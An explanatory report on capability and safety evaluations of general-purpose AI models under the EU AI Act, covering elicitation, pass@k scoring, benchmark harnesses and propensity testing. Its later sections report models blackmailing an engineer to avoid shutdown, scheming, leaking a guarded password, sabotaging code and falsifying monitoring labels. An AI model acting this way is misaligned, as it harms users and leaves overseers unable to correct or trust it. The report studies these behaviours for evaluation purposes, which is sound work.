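# Capability Evaluations and Safety Evaluations of General-Purpose AI Models, and Their Role in Managing Systemic Risk

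## General-purpose models, systemic risk and the two questions a test can ask

A capability evaluation tests what a large AI model can do when testers push it to perform. A safety evaluation tests whether the model's use is safe, which depends on how the model tends to behave, whether the protections around it hold, and who uses it and where. The two can give very different results. Suppose a model can explain, correctly and in order, how to carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. Its developer has trained it to refuse such requests and sells access only through an online service where software scans conversations and staff can close suspicious accounts. The model has the dangerous capability, but its use may still be safe, depending on how often the refusals fail, how easily a determined user can get around them, and how quickly anyone notices.

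If the developer posts the same model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) for anyone to download, the answer to the first question stays the same. The answer to the second gets worse, because a downloader can remove the refusals with a little extra training and nobody is monitoring the conversations. A much weaker model that never refuses but gets the procedure wrong every time would fail any test of refusals, yet its instructions would be useless to an attacker. A single "safety" score could not distinguish these cases.

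### The models and the law that covers them

Much of the exact vocabulary comes from the European Union's AI Act. In late 2024, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues described the EU as the only jurisdiction that required evaluations of general-purpose models (*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*).

The official legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping, before they reach the market. As a rough first check, the Commission asks whether a model generates language, images or video and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train.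 It allows for exceptions, both among models that meet these criteria and among models that don't.

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. The model is the trained core, and the system is the product built around it, including the chat window, tools, filters and accounts. In the laboratory example, the tendency to refuse belongs to the model, while the scanning software is part of the system. Anyone who tests the model through the online service is therefore testing both.

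The legal duties fall on the provider. The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A company in California is a provider if it offers its model in the EU. A company that adapts someone else's model usually is not, because the European Commission treats it as a provider only when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

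Some general-purpose models are also classified as having systemic risk, which Article 3 defines by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model.

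A model must therefore have high-impact capabilities to pose systemic risk in this sense. A small model that gives biased advice to loan officers may do harm, and other laws may apply to it, but it does not pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

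### The Code of Practice and its four risks

The Act is vague about how providers should meet these duties, so the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to fill the gap. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a provider who follows the Code is following the law. However, according to the Code's statement of objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show another way of doing so. When the Code came out, CSET reported that Meta had already declined to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support.

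The chapter that matters for testing is the one on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Its full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Every signatory must examine four specified risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model makes it much easier for a malicious person to develop, acquire or use such a weapon, or makes the damage much greater. Accidents count as well as attacks.
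- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people with important decisions to make, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

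Press summaries do not always match this list. For example, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes threats to fundamental rights alongside the four. The Code instead groups fundamental rights with public health, safety, public security and society as a whole, as broader concerns that providers must examine for further systemic risks.

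The four risks also call for the two kinds of test to different degrees. For weapons and cyberattacks, much of the worry is what a model would let a hostile person achieve, so evaluators first need to find out what it can do. The Code traces loss of control partly to abilities such as self-replication and partly to tendencies such as resisting changes to the model's goals or seeking power. A model might have all of those abilities but never use them to resist changes or seek power, and a test of ability alone could not establish that.

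### When the rules apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Commission, *Safer and more transparent AI*, 2026), but its provisions apply in stages. The duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, offered to work informally with providers who had signed the Code and to assume good faith if they had not yet fully implemented it. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

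Enforcement of the EU's rules for general-purpose models went ahead on schedule. The delays that made headlines concerned a different part of the law, the rules for certain high-risk AI systems. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that the law firm Reed Smith (2026) dates to 27 July 2026, postponed those rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the systems form part of regulated products (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

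The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It soon began using these powers. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers.

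### Benchmarks, red-teaming and safeguards

Benchmarks and red-teaming are both common methods of evaluating AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so that different testers can repeat the measurement and compare models. Red-teaming is more open-ended, with testers acting as adversaries and looking for ways to misuse or compromise the system. The guidance text *Responsible capability scaling* presents the two as complementary, with benchmarks providing numbers that others can easily reproduce and red-teaming providing the attacker's point of view.

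Evaluators can use both benchmarks and red-teaming to test either capability or safety. A benchmark can measure how many virology questions a model answers correctly or how many harmful requests it refuses. A red team can try to get past the model's refusals or to elicit an ability that ordinary prompts do not reveal.

A safeguard, which the Code calls a "safety mitigation", is any measure that keeps a capability from causing harm. The Code's examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, cleaning the training data, and initially limiting access to vetted users. Most of these leave the underlying ability in place. The model in the laboratory example still has the ability to produce the procedure, but its refusals make that ability hard to measure. If it refuses every question on a biology test, it will score close to zero, and testers will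 learn how often it refuses but almost nothing about how well it can answer biology questions.

Developers get around this with a helpful-only version of the model, which has no refusal training. The Code provides for this too. In the text that the Future of Life Institute hosts, evaluation teams should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists", and enough engineering support to spot refusals that artificially lower capability estimates. One model may exist in many versions, with different tools or safeguards. In the Code's glossary, "model" covers, for risk assessment, all the versions that together make up the risk. These include the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and the widely used ones, so a provider cannot assess only the version that customers see.

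### Two meanings of "safety evaluation"

The phrase "safety evaluation" has a broad meaning and a narrow one. The broad one owes much to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), whose 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. The paper called for two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous capability evaluations would establish whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, and the paper listed nine abilities to test, including cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition. Alignment evaluations would establish whether the model has a propensity to use those abilities to cause such harm. The paper used "safety evaluation" loosely for both kinds. A companion article, *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), likewise referred to "model safety evaluations, including those assessing extreme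 risks".

Others explicitly adopted the broad meaning. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by research topic and placed nine under "safety evaluations". In their main text, that heading covers both of Shevlane's categories. Their summary table, however, describes it as assessing whether a system "possesses dangerous capabilities" and does not mention tendencies. A reader who saw only the table would therefore take "safety evaluations" to mean roughly what this report calls capability evaluations.

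The broad meaning has a sensible basis because it classifies a test by its purpose, and the purpose of testing whether a model can help build a weapon is safety. If the model does very badly at the task, that is evidence that it will not be much help to someone building a weapon.

In the narrow sense, whether a test is a "safety evaluation" depends on what it measures, and the phrase covers only tests of behaviour and safeguards. Few writers state this definition, but some use the phrase this way. Paskov and colleagues, for example, describe how Meta evaluated the safety of its Llama 3 model by testing its propensity to comply with requests for harmful content. In their view, the evaluation is a poor guide to real-world risk because it did not account for how cheaply users can remove the model's safeguards through fine-tuning (a round of further training). The criticism seems right to the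 extent that people actually remove the safeguards, since a good refusal rate in the model Meta released may not hold for the version an attacker uses.

The same paper describes capability as how a model *could* behave in real-world deployment and alignment as how it *would* behave. This distinction works well for the model in the laboratory example, which could explain the procedure but would refuse if an ordinary user asked. It works less well for the rest of the service. The software that scans conversations and the staff who close accounts also affect whether anyone comes to harm, but they are not part of how the model would behave. A safety evaluation therefore has to cover more than the model's tendencies.

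From here on, this report uses "safety evaluation" in the narrow sense, to mean a test of a model's propensities, its safeguards or its effects in use. The main reason is that under the broad meaning, "the model passed its safety evaluation" could mean either that the model was too weak to help with anything dangerous or that a capable model refused when it should have. The first result is reassuring only until someone finds a way to get more out of the model, and the second only until someone finds a way past the refusals, so a provider or regulator would want to watch for different things in each case.

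The choice has no legal force. The Code refers only to "model evaluations", which are to assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances are what a model's configuration and setting allow it to do, such as the tools it can use and how much it may do without supervision. Much of the research literature also uses "safety evaluations" in the broad sense, so the term usually includes capability tests when Shevlane or Delaney and their colleagues use it.

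## What a capability evaluation measures

To test whether a model can do something, an evaluator first has to decide what counts as being able to do it. For example, it isn't obvious whether a model has the capability to explain a dangerous procedure if it refuses every request to do so, or if it gets the explanation right only once in fifty attempts.

### What "can" means

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by Harding and Sharadin, adapts an account from the philosophy of human abilities. Roughly, a model has the capability to do a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that language models have intentions. In their sense, a model "tries" to add two numbers if adding is the best explanation of its output.

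Under the full definition, a model can do a task if its attempts reliably succeed across a range of examples under at least one set of background conditions (a prompt, sampling settings, tools and so on). Success must be reliable so that luck does not count. A program that picked every word at random would eventually print a correct chemical synthesis, but that would not mean it could do chemistry. One set of conditions is enough because a model that fails a poorly designed test may still have the ability, just as a person who can spot a forged Ming vase still has that skill in a badly lit room.

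The condition about trying excludes correct answers that the model reaches in some other way. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer will be correct, but the model may not have added the numbers. Harding and Sharadin check for this by changing something that should affect the answer, then something that should not. If the user replaces 23 with 24, a model that is adding will answer 58, while a model following the instruction will still answer 57. Rewording the question without changing the numbers should not change the answer. New questions similarly expose a model that has memorised the answers to a published test.

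On this account, a refusal does not count as a failed attempt, because the model has not attempted the task. Suppose a model refuses 190 of 200 questions, answers the other ten and gets nine right. Its raw score is 4.5 percent, but it succeeded in 90 percent of its attempts. Ten attempts are little evidence, however, and the questions it answered may have been the mildest in the set. Testing a helpful-only version would show how the model does on all 200.

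Harding and Sharadin argue that refusal training usually changes how often a model tries a task, but not how often it succeeds when it tries. They admit that perfect refusal training is a difficult case. If no prompt could make the model try, people would probably say it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest adding a requirement that some action leading to success is practically available to the model. For misuse, the practical problem is knowing that no prompt could make the model try.

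The model that succeeds once in fifty attempts is harder to classify, because the definition puts no number on "reliably". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets one cut-off near zero, below which success is effectively impossible, and a higher one, above which the model solves a task reliably. A success rate of 2 percent would normally fall between them. In everyday speech this model can't do the task, just as a surgeon who succeeds once in fifty operations can't perform the operation. But Harding and Sharadin note that the required reliability depends on the capability, and that for something like hate speech a single instance may be a concern. The consequences of a failed attempt for the user also matter.

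### Repeated attempts and the patience of a misuser

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.05:

- one attempt gives a 5 percent chance of success;
- ten attempts give 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent;
- fifty attempts give 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent.

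A model with a true success rate of one in fifty has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. Someone who needs a single working program to break into a server can tolerate 49 failures. A test that allows one attempt per task measures what a user would get from a single try, but attackers can keep trying when attempts are cheap.

Developers often report "pass@k", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to a Future of Life Institute comparison of models from 2025, Anthropic reported pass@5 on long-form virology questions, and OpenAI reported pass@12 on capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises where the solver must retrieve a hidden string. Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. A model with a 5 percent chance on every task would score about 23 percent at pass@5 and 46 percent at pass@12, so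 a score means little without its k. Willison reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2 percent "within four attempts" on a test of reverse-engineering software. If the attempts were independent, its average single-attempt success rate could have been as low as 70 percent.

The formula can also overstate the danger. An average of 5 percent might mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the other nineteen, in which case fifty attempts would still solve only 5 percent of the tasks. Testers therefore need to run the repeated attempts rather than extrapolate from the first. Repeated attempts also help only if the user can recognise a success. Checking a program written to break into a system may take seconds, because it either gets in or doesn't. A novice with fifty different laboratory protocols may not know which is right, and checking each could take weeks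 and use up scarce materials. It therefore makes sense to allow many more attempts for the software task than for the laboratory one.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its new model would enable someone with ordinary programming skills to break into a small hospital's network. The testers first write down the threat scenario: who the attacker is, what they want and what resources they have. Here the attacker works alone, has a month and a few thousand euros for computing, and knows no security specialists. These details determine most of the testers' later choices, including the number of attempts.

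The testers can't attack a real hospital, so they build thirty simulated networks with the kinds of flaws that hospital networks have. Harding and Sharadin call the difference between what a benchmark measures and what people care about an "operationalisation gap". If nobody is watching the simulated networks for intruders, the results may overstate what the model could do against a defended network. If the testers copied the flaws from published write-ups, the model may have memorised the solutions.

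Next the testers choose the model version, preferably a helpful-only one, and begin elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full performance. They give the model the tools an attacker would have, such as a terminal and a code editor. They set a computing budget, study the failed runs and rewrite the prompts. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reported several of these measures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, including revising prompts after failures in its weapons-related tests. The institute lists elicitation as "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, though some of them may have done more than they published. Signatories of the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art.

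Testers may also fine-tune the model on similar tasks, but this could add an ability rather than reveal one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes behaviours the model can already reach more likely from training that expands the set it can reach. The type of training doesn't determine which of these happens. High-quality demonstrations can teach a model something new, while training by reward may only amplify what was there. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if fine-tuning produces success with very little computing power, relative to the original training, the model probably had the ability already. The distinction may not matter much for the hospital scenario, because testers should count the result either way if the attacker could afford the same fine-tuning and had the access to do it.

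Scoring is fairly simple in this example, because the model either retrieves a hidden file or does not. Partial credit may still be useful, since a model that completes nine of ten stages may need only a little human help to finish. Testers should read the records of failed runs. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating one failed item as proof of a missing capability, because the cause may be ambiguous wording, an unlucky output or software that misread the answer. It recommends looking for consistent patterns across groups of similar tasks.

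Suppose the model breaks into nine of the thirty networks. To interpret that number, the developer needs a human baseline, so it gives the same networks and time limit to professional security testers and to ordinary programmers. The baseline can vary a lot depending on who is tested and which statistic is used. For ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a baseline from about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, says that humans can solve all the games, while OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent. Both can be true, because the baseline for each level leaves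 out everyone who didn't finish it. A human baseline can't show how much better people do with the model's help, so measuring that requires an uplift study.

Finally, the developer compares the result with a threshold, which it should have set before the test. For example, it might treat the model as having the capability if the model breaks into a fifth of the networks within the attacker's budget. The threshold should be below the level that would worry the developer, because better tools and prompts may improve the model's performance after the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that uses such a "safety buffer" and says it may test more often, or move its alert threshold, if progress makes the buffer inadequate. The paper gives that developer only 25 percent for its treatment of later enhancements, and says the score would be higher if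 the developer gave more detail on how it made sure the buffer was wide enough.

### Question sets, agent tasks and expert red-teaming

The hospital test is an agent task, in which the model uses tools over many steps. A set of questions about network security would have been cheaper. Question sets are good for checking knowledge and short reasoning, and anyone can repeat them. Their scores have to be compared with chance, since guessing on a test with ten options per question scores about 10 percent. A model that knows very little about networks will probably not break into one, so a question set can be a useful first screen. But a high score does not show that the model can use its knowledge when something unexpected goes wrong.

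Agent tasks test whether a model can complete a job with many steps. If a job has twenty steps and a model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, it will finish the job only about 36 percent of the time. A model that notices and repairs its errors will do far better, but a question set would not reveal the difference. However, agent tasks measure the model together with its tools, in simulations that are usually tidier than the real world. They also vary widely in difficulty. Willison lists GPT-6 Astra's scores on two security tests as 100 percent on ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, so either score alone would give a poor idea of the model's hacking ability.

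Expert red-teaming is most useful where nobody can write an answer key in advance. Harding and Sharadin's examples are new scientific discoveries, for which humans don't yet have the answers, and making new pathogens, which would be dangerous to test directly. A virologist talking to a model can follow up a vague answer, spot a plausible mistake that would ruin an experiment, or pursue an idea that no question-writer had thought of. But one success after a week of conversation doesn't establish a success rate, and another expert might not reproduce it. The virologist may also have unknowingly included much of the answer in the prompts, in which case a novice would get much less from the same model.

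### How far elicitation moves a score

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can depend on the test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The setups differed in their harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines as the software around a model that sets which tools it can reach, what it remembers between requests and how it handles long conversations.

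ARC Prize published results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses, and the model's score depended heavily on the harness. With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote down, and its best score was 62.7 percent. The adapted harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, and the best score was 99.9 percent. The amount of reasoning that the testers allowed also mattered, mostly with the standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5 percent at the "low" setting to 62.7 percent at the maximum. Scores with the adapted harness never fell below 96.7 percent.

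OpenAI had noticed the problem in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize has since run both kinds of setup itself and also found a large gap.

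ARC Prize reports both results because the standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapted one measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. For dangerous capabilities, the setup that gets the best performance is usually more relevant, since a determined misuser will look for whatever works. The setup also matters outside puzzle games. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation organisation METR on agent tasks, where changes in elicitation made a much larger difference than changes of model version.

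### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model completes a task and the testers have ruled out luck, memorised answers and hints in the prompt, then it has the capability, even if it later fails under other conditions. If it fails, it may lack the capability, or the testers may not have found the conditions in which it would succeed. This asymmetry follows from Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, which requires only one set of conditions that works. One success shows that such a set exists, but nobody can try every possible prompt, tool and setting to show that it doesn't. For example, changing two settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3 percent, so the original score was not the limit of its ability.

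Even with perfect elicitation, a test can also miss a capability because it includes too few attempts. A model with a 0.5 percent chance of success per attempt has a 78 percent chance of failing all 50 attempts in a test, but a user who runs it 500 times has a 92 percent chance of at least one success.

A model's failure can still be good evidence that it lacks a capability if the testers tried hard to elicit it. The evidence is stronger when several skilled teams have tried, with good tools, generous budgets and some fine-tuning, and when later improvements to the setup stopped raising the score. If the score was still rising with every improvement, the testers should expect others to push it higher. They also need some reason to believe that the model was not deliberately underperforming.

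### General and risk-specific capabilities

ARC-AGI-3 uses puzzle games to measure a general capability, a broad skill at learning and planning that a model can apply to many tasks. Risk-specific capabilities would contribute directly to a particular serious harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives four examples, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon. These examples closely match the Code's four specified risks.

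Developers now report both kinds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, alongside the 100 percent on ExploitBench. The contents list of *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra has sections on biological threats, cyber threats and AI self-improvement, as well as a general capabilities index.

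Anderljung and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly as models advance, so general scores can help to decide which models need closer testing. But these scores are a poor substitute for that testing. A model may be excellent at mathematics and know little virology, perhaps because its developer removed that material from the training data. A system can also be dangerous without general ability. Anderljung and colleagues describe a narrow drug-discovery system that would have failed a general exam, yet produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to finding toxic molecules.

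### Turning many benchmarks into one score

The AI Act's term "high-impact capabilities" refers to the level of the most advanced models, so applying it requires comparing models' overall capabilities. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests making this comparison with a single number. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published the study as outside scientific advice, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

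The method uses principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique for summarising many related measurements in a few numbers. It works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In the simplest case, there are two benchmarks, and here their scores have a correlation of 0.8. The analyst first puts both on the same scale by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average). The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the two scores that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Each weight is about 0.71, and this sum, the first principal component, captures 90 percent of the variation between models. A model one standard deviation above average on both benchmarks scores 1.41. A model one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second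 scores 0, the same as a model that is average on both, so the single number does not show that its results are uneven.

Hobbhahn and colleagues did the same with 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They interpret the first component as general capability. For any model, the score is the sum over the benchmarks of

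weight × (model's result − average result) ÷ standard deviation.

The weights, averages and standard deviations stay fixed once the analyst has computed them, which simplifies the calculation. The analyst writes each benchmark result as a fraction of 1, multiplies MMLU-Pro by 2.60, GPQA-diamond by 3.27, MATH-level-5 by 2.30 and HumanEval by 1.98, then adds the products and subtracts 5.25.

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, this gives 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. The study uses GPT-4o as its example of a reference model, so any model that scores at least 0.99 would count as having high-impact capabilities. It leaves the real choice of reference model to the regulator. These are some of its results:

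| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.66 |

Qwen2.5-72B does worse than GPT-4o on general knowledge and programming, but its lead in mathematics more than offsets this. Mistral Large falls just below the threshold. To save money, the study suggests testing in tiers, so that a model scoring below, for example, 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests.

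The first component explains 69 percent of the variation between the models, so the score leaves out almost a third of it. The four benchmarks have nearly equal influence, and a plain average of the results ranks the models in the table in the same order. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a similar simplified version, which they think would lose very little.

The study also checked whether small changes upset the ranking. Adding random errors of about 5 percentage points to the results reversed the order of only about 4 percent of model pairs, and leaving out any one benchmark had a similar effect. These checks are reassuring about random noise, but less so about broken tests. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of its token allowance (a limit on the amount of text) before submitting an answer. The full table also gives Llama 2 7B, a small model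 from 2023, a higher result in mathematics than OpenAI's o1-preview, which is hard to believe. The study describes its data as a proof of concept with known failures and a few estimated entries.

The proposal also handles elicitation differently than a dangerous capability test does. It prescribes the same simple prompting for every model and does not require the best agent software, because it aims to compare models rather than find the most each can do. That seems reasonable for a ranking, but as DeepSeek-R1 shows, identical treatment can still put a particular model at a disadvantage.

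The benchmarks also become outdated quickly. The study recommends updating them and the threshold every six months, and it noted in 2025 that HumanEval might already be too easy to separate the leading models. The other three have probably become too easy since then. A companion JRC study, *A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation*, suggests rating models in four cognitive domains, such as attention and search or quantitative and logical reasoning, according to how demanding the tasks are. These ratings would show more of a model's uneven profile than a single score does.

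## What a safety evaluation measures: tendencies and safeguards

A capability test succeeds if testers find one set of conditions in which the model can do the task, so they may prompt and equip it however they like. Safety testers have less freedom, because they are trying to learn what will happen in conditions that other people choose.

Safety evaluations can measure a model's tendencies and the safeguards around it. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it could act otherwise. For example, testers might put a model in charge of a company's accounts, give it a deadline, a legitimate way to meet it and a forbidden shortcut, and record how often it takes the shortcut. A safeguard evaluation measures whether the protections around a model hold when someone tries to defeat them. Here the possible wrongdoer is the user rather than the model, which may behave well until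 the user finds a prompt that gets past the protections.

A model's refusals are both a tendency and a safeguard. A safety evaluation can measure the tendency by counting how often the model refuses plainly worded requests for help with a crime, and can test how well it works as a safeguard by checking whether the model still refuses when a user disguises the request.

### Putting a model in a tempting situation

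A model's failure to take a harmful action is not evidence of good behaviour if the model was incapable of it. To avoid this problem, *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) placed each model in a simulated job with a safe tool and a harmful one, and told it that either would complete the task. The harmful tool only simulated the dangerous action, so a model could choose it without having the skill to do the real thing. The researchers also named the harmful tool, warned the model not to use it, and described the damage it would do.

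The researchers used 979 scenarios covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model copying or deploying itself without permission). They ran each scenario once under each of six kinds of pressure, such as a shortage of time or a threat to the model's own survival, for a total of 5,874 tasks.

In PropensityBench, the safe tool never works. Every correct call returns an error the model can't fix, so the model has to keep trying, give up, or use the tool it has been warned about. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model will accept failure rather than break a rule. This is a harder test than a choice between two working tools, but probably a more realistic one.

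Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest propensity score, 79.0 percent under pressure, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent when the researchers gave the harmful tools innocuous names without changing the tools' functions or the warnings. o4-mini seems to have been reacting largely to the alarming names rather than to the consequences. Sehwag and colleagues also found little relationship between a model's general capability and its propensity score, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

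None of these percentages estimates how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. The right test conditions are also less clear than for a capability test. Serious misbehaviour may be too rare to observe in everyday conditions. Extreme pressure makes it easier to observe, but the result may then depend more on the pressure than on the model. A propensity score therefore needs to be reported with a description of the scenario, much as a pass@k score needs to be reported with the value of k.

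In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a broader set of tests, with each company running its internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) published its results in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, which compares Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of OpenAI's own models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests.

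In OpenAI's tests for scheming (deceiving people in pursuit of a hidden goal), o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Letting a model reason before acting did not always help, and Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning. In another test, the models had to keep a password secret from a user who was trying to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 got perfect scores on the easier version. But in one conversation OpenAI published, Opus 4 correctly identified the user's trick in its private reasoning and then revealed the password anyway.

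According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models in Anthropic's half of the tests appeared seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often than o3 did, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

These results make it hard to compare the two companies' models. For one of OpenAI's tests, human testers had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models fail, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to Anthropic's Claude models. The Claude models did well, but they may have weaknesses that nobody had searched for. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reported that Anthropic's team described the science of alignment evaluations as "new and far from mature".

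### Automated audits

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so developers also use automated audits. A language model acting as the auditor invents a scenario, plays the user, simulates any tool results, and changes its approach as the conversation develops. Another model then scores the transcript for deception, cooperation with misuse and other faults.

An audit can cover far more situations than a fixed test, but only ones the auditor thinks of, and the scoring model makes mistakes. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes evaluations like Petri, the company's own auditing tool, as "only proxies for real-world misalignment". In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed four case studies of models from several developers that sabotaged code, assisted fraud or falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. A case study can establish that a behaviour occurs,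 but not how often.

### Training on the test

Developers use propensity tests to find behaviour that needs fixing, and the fix can make the test less informative. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports several attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers measured the results with three scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

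The team generated tens of thousands of similar cases, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and trained on them. This reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1 percent.

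Training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, although the problem looked almost gone in the three scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider the method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

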